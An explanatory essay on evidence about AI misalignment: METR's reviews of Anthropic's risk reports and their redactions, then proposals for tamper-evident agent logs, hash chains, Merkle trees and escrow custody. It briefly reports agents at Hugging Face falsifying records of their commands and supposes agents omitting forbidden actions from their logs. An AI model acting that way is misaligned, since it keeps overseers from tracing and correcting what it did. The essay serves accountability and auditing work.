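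Anthropic's access terms are more generous than OpenAI's, but its power to redact can limit what the public learns in much the same way. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

### What METR saw in the risk report

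METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment came from an earlier, narrower arrangement. In August, Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report covering February to July, which raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic gave METR the internal version, which contained material it had withheld from the public.

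In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on that internal version. They had no interviews, transcripts or models from Anthropic for the review, which they describe as fairly lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

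METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. It reached this view mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because it trusted Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

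The withheld examples gave METR a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than the public evidence would have. This matters more for future models than for July's. If July's models are safe because they are weak, that reason will stop holding as models become more capable, and Anthropic will then depend on the monitoring that METR found less convincing.

Suppose a public report describes 20 cases of misbehaviour, all of which the company's monitors caught, and the private version adds five that they missed. A reader of the private version would calculate that the monitors caught 80% of cases, but a reader of the public report would think they caught everything, even though the report need not contain anything false.

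Someone who has only the public report can't check METR's judgement about the examples. The examples might be evidence of a basic flaw, or only of a few unlucky misses that Anthropic has since fixed. METR might have given too much weight to a vivid case. METR's statement that Anthropic made no redactions is true of the review, but Anthropic had already removed the examples from the report that the review discusses. A reader could easily take the statement to mean that all the evidence was public.

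A separate METR review, published in November, served readers better because METR could publish a comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports, so anyone can decide whether the public wording was misleading. The public report said that AI was not yet speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of two. That was technically accurate but rather too comforting, since the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speedup above two was plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

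METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It thought the evidence in Anthropic's earlier report was inadequate too, but accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research, which outsiders can at least check for themselves.

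### Trust in the assessor

Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust the people who did. Gyges argues that METR is not independent enough to deserve that trust. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

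The stronger concern is that assessors depend on the developer's continued permission. METR's reviews are not favours to a friend, since it has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence several times. But it could do so only because Anthropic kept inviting it back. OpenAI's protocols for its own assessors, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. These may deal with friendships and job offers, but they can't stop a developer from ending the arrangement.

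Common disclosure standards could help readers decide how far to trust an assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes one, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. If other assessors do the same, a reader could compare two reports that both find a model safe and notice, for example, that one team chose its own transcripts while the other read a set the developer had picked. Assessors would also find it harder to leave out an embarrassing condition, such as a veto over publication.

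Applying AEF-1 would not have shown readers what was in the examples that Anthropic withheld. A disclosure standard covers the conditions of an assessment, and readers can know all of those conditions without being able to check the conclusion. To check it, a second assessor would have to read the same evidence, so either Anthropic would have to let another team in or an independent body would have to hold a copy.

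## Proposals for tamper-evident logs and independent custody

Researchers have proposed that companies keep tamper-evident logs of their AI agents, in which anyone can detect later changes or deletions. Companies would give short fingerprints of these logs to someone they do not control, who could help protect the evidence without being able to read it. Other proposals would put a full copy of the records outside the company. Most of this work exists only as papers, drafts and prototypes, but the mathematics behind it is old and reliable.

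### What to record

Ezell and colleagues propose that a developer's incident report include the exact model version, the tools the agent could use and a redacted log. In case investigators ask for more, the developer would keep the full inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as safety filters and the code that passes the model's requests to its tools. It would also keep a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. If a shopping agent buys forty chairs instead of four, the contents of the basket at each stage could show whether the error came from the agent or the shop's website.

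Proposals from 2026 put more emphasis on who authorised an action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) would record what the model proposed, which rules the system checked, who approved the action, what actually ran and what changed as a result. It would also record what the agent had read, which software version it used and who had delegated the task. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds to this list how much autonomy the agent had in practice, and warns that manipulated text in an agent's context may disappear once the run ends.

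*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It proposes a narrower requirement of one signed record for each "material action", such as making a payment, changing a contract or opening regulated data. This keeps the log small, but an investigator might not learn what led up to the action.

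The proposals disagree about whether to log the chain of thought. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends logging an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because it raises privacy and trade-secret problems and because model providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it. That is reasonable for a customer, but a developer has no such excuse for leaving out its own agents' reasoning. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' reasoning helped show that some of them had falsified records of their commands.

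*Safety cases we can check together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers put a fingerprint of each released model in its version name, make unalterable transcripts of the safety tests they report, and deposit a copy of the model. The California and New York laws do not require developers to keep such transcripts.

### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is always 32 bytes for SHA-256, the function used in most of these proposals. Changing a single comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

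A hash chain links the entries of a log:

1. The software joins the first record to a starting value, usually a row of zeros, and hashes the result. This gives the first fingerprint.
2. It joins that fingerprint to the second record and hashes them together.
3. It repeats this for every new record.

In symbols,

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *r*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every record before it.

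Suppose an agent makes payments of $200, $950 and $75. Real fingerprints are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy hash function. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new payment and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 0. Someone later changes the $950 payment to $50.

| Entry | Original record | Original fingerprint | Record after the change | Recalculated fingerprint |
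|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | 200 | $200 | 200 |
| 2 | $950 | 350 | $50 | 450 |
| 3 | $75 | 525 | $75 | 225 |

If the culprit changes only the payment, the stored fingerprint of 350 no longer matches the recalculated 450. Replacing 350 with 450 creates a mismatch in the third entry, whose stored fingerprint of 525 should now be 225. If the culprit replaces that too, the whole log is consistent again. A computer can recalculate a real chain of millions of entries quickly, so a company that holds both the log and the fingerprints can change past entries without leaving a mismatch.

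Digital signatures do not stop an organisation from rewriting its own log. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), each organisation signs its own log entries. This makes it hard for an agent without the signing key to forge an entry, but the organisation holds the key and can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original.

The company therefore has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider before any dispute starts. If the outsider recorded 525, a log that ends in 225 is not the original. That one number is enough to protect all three entries, and a properly designed fingerprint reveals nothing about the payments.

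Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on an artificial log of 10,000 events. Using the chain alone, they detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tried. They missed changes to the final event because there is no later entry to check it against. They also could not detect a fork, in which a company keeps two consistent versions of a log and shows them to different people. With outside fingerprints, they detected every change and every fork. These results follow almost directly from the mathematics, so they are little evidence of how well the system would withstand a real attacker.

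A company can still rewrite anything it has recorded since it last lodged a fingerprint, so lodging one every hour leaves up to an hour's records unprotected. A fingerprint also shows only that a record existed by a certain time, and the action the record describes could have happened much earlier.

### Checking one record among a million

Checking one conversation in a hash chain is awkward for a court because the calculation also runs through every later record. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one fingerprint, called the root, remains.

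With eight records, the software produces eight fingerprints, then four, then two, then the root. To check record 3, a court needs that record, the fingerprint of record 4, the combined fingerprint for records 1 and 2, and the combined fingerprint for records 5 to 8. The court computes record 3's fingerprint, combines it with the other three in that order, and compares the result with the root the outsider holds. The three supplied fingerprints are called sibling hashes because each sits beside the court's own result at one level of the tree.

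Each additional level of the tree doubles the number of records it can hold but adds only one sibling hash to the check. Checking one record among 1,048,576 (2²⁰) therefore takes 20 sibling hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, and the court does not have to see any of the other records.

Developers could use Merkle trees to give users receipts for their chats. A user who kept a copy of a chat and its sibling hashes could later prove that the copy matched the developer's record, even if the developer had deleted its own copy. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already uses Merkle trees to protect billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

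The cost can be small. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches of 100 and record a root for each batch on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. They estimate this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the lower rate, a developer could fingerprint the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for break-ins for about $11,000, counting each transcript as one event.

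A blockchain is most useful when two companies in a dispute have not already agreed on a neutral record-keeper. An AI developer can usually arrange for one beforehand. It could send the same daily root to a regulator, a university and a competitor, and could then hide a change only if all three helped. Emirdag would give the job to an independent "Evidence Custodian" with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour.

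### What fingerprints cannot show

A fingerprint does not show that a record was true when the software wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run agents and record what they do. They gave one harness a hash chain and made it keep false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it invented a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its checks in all 28 runs. A hash chain will also preserve a command result that an agent faked before the log captured it.

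Fingerprints also don't show that a log is complete. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, lost some of the model's replies in 19 of 28 runs, even though no one had tampered with the logs. When the model asked to use several tools at once, for example, the harness refused and recorded neither the request nor the refusal. The records looked orderly, and Dai and colleagues noticed the gaps only because they had kept another log outside the harness.

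Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better signatures cannot reveal an action that an agent left out of its log. If an agent sends a forbidden email in March and doesn't log it, the log and its valid fingerprints are the same as if the agent had never sent the email, so no examination of that log can show whether it did.

Zhao and colleagues propose a "second writer", a separate system that makes its own record of the same actions. In an invented example, a company says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The log may therefore be incomplete, but the mismatch doesn't show who sent the fourth email, because a person could have used the same account.

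A single unapproved email would disprove a company's claim that its AI agents never sent email without approval, provided the log of approvals is complete. To support the claim, the company would need to show that it had captured every email and that someone had approved each one. AI developers that say "our agents never did this" therefore need much better records than critics who have found one example.

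Dai and colleagues tested the use of a second writer, which logged everything that passed between the harness and the model. In one set of runs, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Careful reading of the records was much less effective. Human readers, by majority vote, recognised only 37% of the altered records they examined. One AI model recognised 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the clean ones.

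In one set of runs, the model provider's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' outside log exactly. A provider can therefore keep a second record of calls made by its customers' agents, unless those customers have chosen zero data retention. When a developer runs its own agents, it is both the operator and the model provider, so the best independent record may belong to the owner of the system the agent accessed, as it did with Hugging Face.

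A fingerprint also does not show that the data still exists, because a company can lodge one and then delete the file. *Proof of retention*, another LessWrong post, proposes that developers regularly publish a mathematical proof that they still have the weights of retired models. Anyone could check the proof without receiving the file. This would make promises like Anthropic's much easier to trust, but a developer could register and keep a file full of zeros, so an auditor would first have to confirm that the registered file was the real model.

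A similar check could work for encrypted transcripts. An outsider would ask for random blocks of the archive and check each against the Merkle root. A few hundred requests would usually reveal that 1% of the blocks were missing.

### Four custody designs

The simplest design leaves custody entirely with the developer. A slightly stronger version has an outsider hold cryptographic fingerprints of the records. In an escrow with split keys, the developer deposits an encrypted copy elsewhere, and several parties must cooperate to open it. The most drastic design gives a public body a copy it can read.

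| | Developer only | Developer with outside fingerprints | Encrypted escrow with split keys | Copy at a public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Developer can delete or rewrite records unnoticed | Outsiders can detect rewriting, and missing files if they check, but cannot recover the contents | Developer cannot delete the deposited copy alone | Developer cannot delete the copy, but officials might |
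| Privacy | Developer can read everything | Outsider sees no text | Outsiders can read text only if enough keyholders agree | Officials can read people's conversations |
| Theft | One store to protect | One store to protect | Extra store, but useless without keys | Extra store that the body can decrypt |
| Trade secrets | Stay with developer | Stay with developer | Stay hidden until keyholders open a file | Depend on officials keeping them secret |
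| Cost | Lowest | Slightly higher | Extra storage and key management | Extra storage, security and specialist staff |
| Speed of access | Depends on developer or a court | Depends on developer or a court | Days or weeks, depending on keyholders | Almost immediate |
| Independence from government | High until a court or agency demands records | Equally high | Depends on who holds the keys | Very low |

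Storing cryptographic fingerprints of a developer's records with an outside party improves on leaving custody to the developer alone, and it costs so little that expense is a poor reason to refuse it. But it does not help an injured user whose chat the developer deleted on schedule, unless the user has a copy.

Escrow helps, but the keys are the difficult part. One way to split a key is to treat it as the point where a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and give each keyholder a different point on the line. Any two keyholders can then draw the line and find the key, but one keyholder can't, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. Using a curve instead of a line can raise the number of points needed to three or more.

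Suppose a developer, a regulator, a university, a privacy group and a retired judge each hold a share, and any three together can open a file. If each has an independent 5% chance of losing its share, the chance that three or more lose theirs and make the file unreadable is about 0.1%. The same calculation applies to theft. But the risks are not independent if all five use the same software.

The developer should also use a separate key for each transcript, so that keyholders can open one person's records without exposing everyone else's. *TRUST* (2026), a design for auditing AI reasoning, goes further by giving each auditor keys to only a few steps of a transcript. This protects trade secrets well, but an agent's deception may be obvious only to someone who can read widely separated steps together, for instance a plan near the start and an excuse near the end.

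Keyholders also need rules about old keys. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for running AI models that replaces its keys periodically and does not reconstruct retired ones. This limits the damage from a stolen key, but in an evidence archive it could make old records unreadable. A legal hold would have to stop keyholders from retiring any key that investigators might need.

Escrow does not guarantee that the deposit is genuine, because the developer encrypts the files before handing them over. The developer could deposit worthless files by mistake or on purpose. Keyholders could check by opening a few random files each month, preferably from the developer's own tests so that they don't read users' conversations.

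Storage would probably be cheap. If those 481 million Anthropic transcripts averaged one megabyte each, they would fill 481 terabytes. *Proof of retention* estimates that keeping several terabytes in the cloud costs a few hundred dollars a year, so the whole archive would cost tens of thousands of dollars a year. Guarding the keys and responding to requests would cost more.

A public body could act fastest, but it would need strong data security and technical expertise. Ezell and colleagues warned in 2025 that no secure system existed for sharing detailed incident data and that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse it. They also worried that the public might learn nothing from private investigations, and suggested releasing some of the data or regularly reporting trends.

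The body could instead take copies only after a serious incident, as air accident investigators take flight recorders. This would keep most people's conversations out of official storage, but the body would not get any records the developer had deleted before anyone noticed the problem.

### A bad investment under each design

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant runs on another company's model. The assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product and, after several weeks, makes a transaction that a client never authorised. The cause could be a corrupted document in the firm's database, hidden instructions from an attacker, poisoned training data, a model update or weak controls on transactions.

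Suppose the bad advice begins on 1 March and the transaction takes place on 10 April. On 12 April, a manager at the model developer, afraid of being blamed, edits the transcript so that the client appears to approve the transaction. A regulator asks for the records on 20 April. The developer normally deletes transcripts after 30 days.

If the developer has sole custody, the transcripts from the first three weeks of March are gone. The regulator receives the edited transcript and cannot tell from it that the approval is false. The firm's transaction logs might show that the client never approved the transaction, but only if the firm kept them.

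If the developer lodges a fingerprint with an outsider every day, the edited transcript will no longer match the fingerprint for 10 April. The regulator will know that someone changed the transcript but cannot recover the original. That could still lead a court to suspect that the developer meant to hide something. The fingerprints from March cannot restore the deleted transcripts, but if the firm saved copies with their sibling hashes, the regulator can confirm that the copies are genuine.

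With escrow, the developer deposits an encrypted copy of each transcript on the day it is made, and keyholders agree to keep it for a year. They open only this firm's files, which might take a week. The regulator then finds the original of 10 April, which contains no approval, and the advice from early March. The prompts include the documents the assistant consulted, so the regulator can see whether any of them gave a false description of the product, which is especially useful if the firm has since corrected its database.

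If a public body has a readable copy, the regulator can read all of this on 20 April, and could have noticed the bad advice in March if someone had been looking. The public body also has every other client's questions about debts, divorces and inheritances, most of them unrelated to fraud.

Even with these designs, transcripts alone would not fully explain the assistant's behaviour. To test whether a model update made it more gullible, someone would have to run the old and new versions on the same prompts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that only the model's owner can normally examine its weights and training data. Outsiders also lack a standard way to confirm that they are testing the version that gave the advice.

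### Objections to outside custody

The most obvious objection to a central archive of AI transcripts is that it would attract thieves and foreign spies. Splitting the keys and storing them away from the files protects well against ordinary theft. Storing less would also reduce the risk. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes that the company keep the text and send out only fingerprints. Risky events, such as human approvals, data transfers and changes to an agent's permissions, would get a fingerprint immediately, while routine messages would share one with many others.

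*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) similarly recommends making only the most important records tamper-evident, to protect privacy. But people can't always tell in advance which records will matter most. A note that one agent left for another during a training run in May 2026 would have looked less important than a bank transfer, yet it was an early sign of what happened at Hugging Face. Since fingerprints take little computation and contain no text, a developer could reasonably fingerprint every record and put only the riskier ones in escrow.

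The security objection is stronger for model weights because a thief could run a stolen model. *Proof of retention* avoids this problem by leaving the only copy where it is. This protects against deletion, but investigators would still need the developer's permission or a court order to use the model.

People also object that permanent logs conflict with the right to have personal data deleted. The usual answer is to store the text outside the permanent log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, keeps text separate from the hash chain and erases it when its retention period ends. The chain keeps the text's fingerprint and the system's decision on each tool the agent asked to use, and the system adds an entry recording the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and might notice, for example, that a company erased an unusual number of records just after an accident.

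Bindschaedler and colleagues propose destroying a record's encryption key, which makes its text unreadable even in forgotten backups. But in their design, the master key for a batch can regenerate the key to each record in it, so the company must also destroy or replace the master key. If five parties hold key shares and any three can open a file, at least three would have to destroy their shares. The researchers do not claim that destroying keys always satisfies European data protection law.

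Emirdag's draft keeps a plain hash of each redacted item, and someone can sometimes recover the item by hashing guesses until one matches. A ten-digit phone number has only 10 billion possibilities, and a modern graphics card could try them all within seconds. Adding a long random value before hashing, and destroying that value along with the text, would prevent this. Without that step, a permanent log could keep personal data that its owner believes is gone.

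Deletion can also destroy evidence that someone else needs. If a user asks a developer to erase a chat about a planned attack, destroying the key would make the escrowed copy unreadable too. Legislators or a judge must decide whether the user's privacy or the victims' lawsuit should prevail, since cryptography can't settle that question, and the keyholders must then be able to pause the deletion.

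Split keys are weakest as an answer to the objection that governments could use these archives for surveillance. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that links AI agents to the people responsible for them. One state agency knows the person's identity and another knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, so neither can identify an agent's owner alone. Although several of its authors work for state bodies, the paper acknowledges that a government able to compel both agencies can combine the information.

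They argue that if someone has to compel two agencies, each will at least have a record of it. That would help only if a court or journalist could later see those records. They also suggest choosing a design based on whether companies or the state pose the greater threat, which is sensible for chatbot transcripts. A country with weak courts should be much more reluctant to create a public archive of its citizens' conversations.

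Developers could put some keyholders abroad so that no single government could easily order all of them to open a file. But a foreign keyholder might also refuse or delay a legitimate request, such as one from a court investigating a death.
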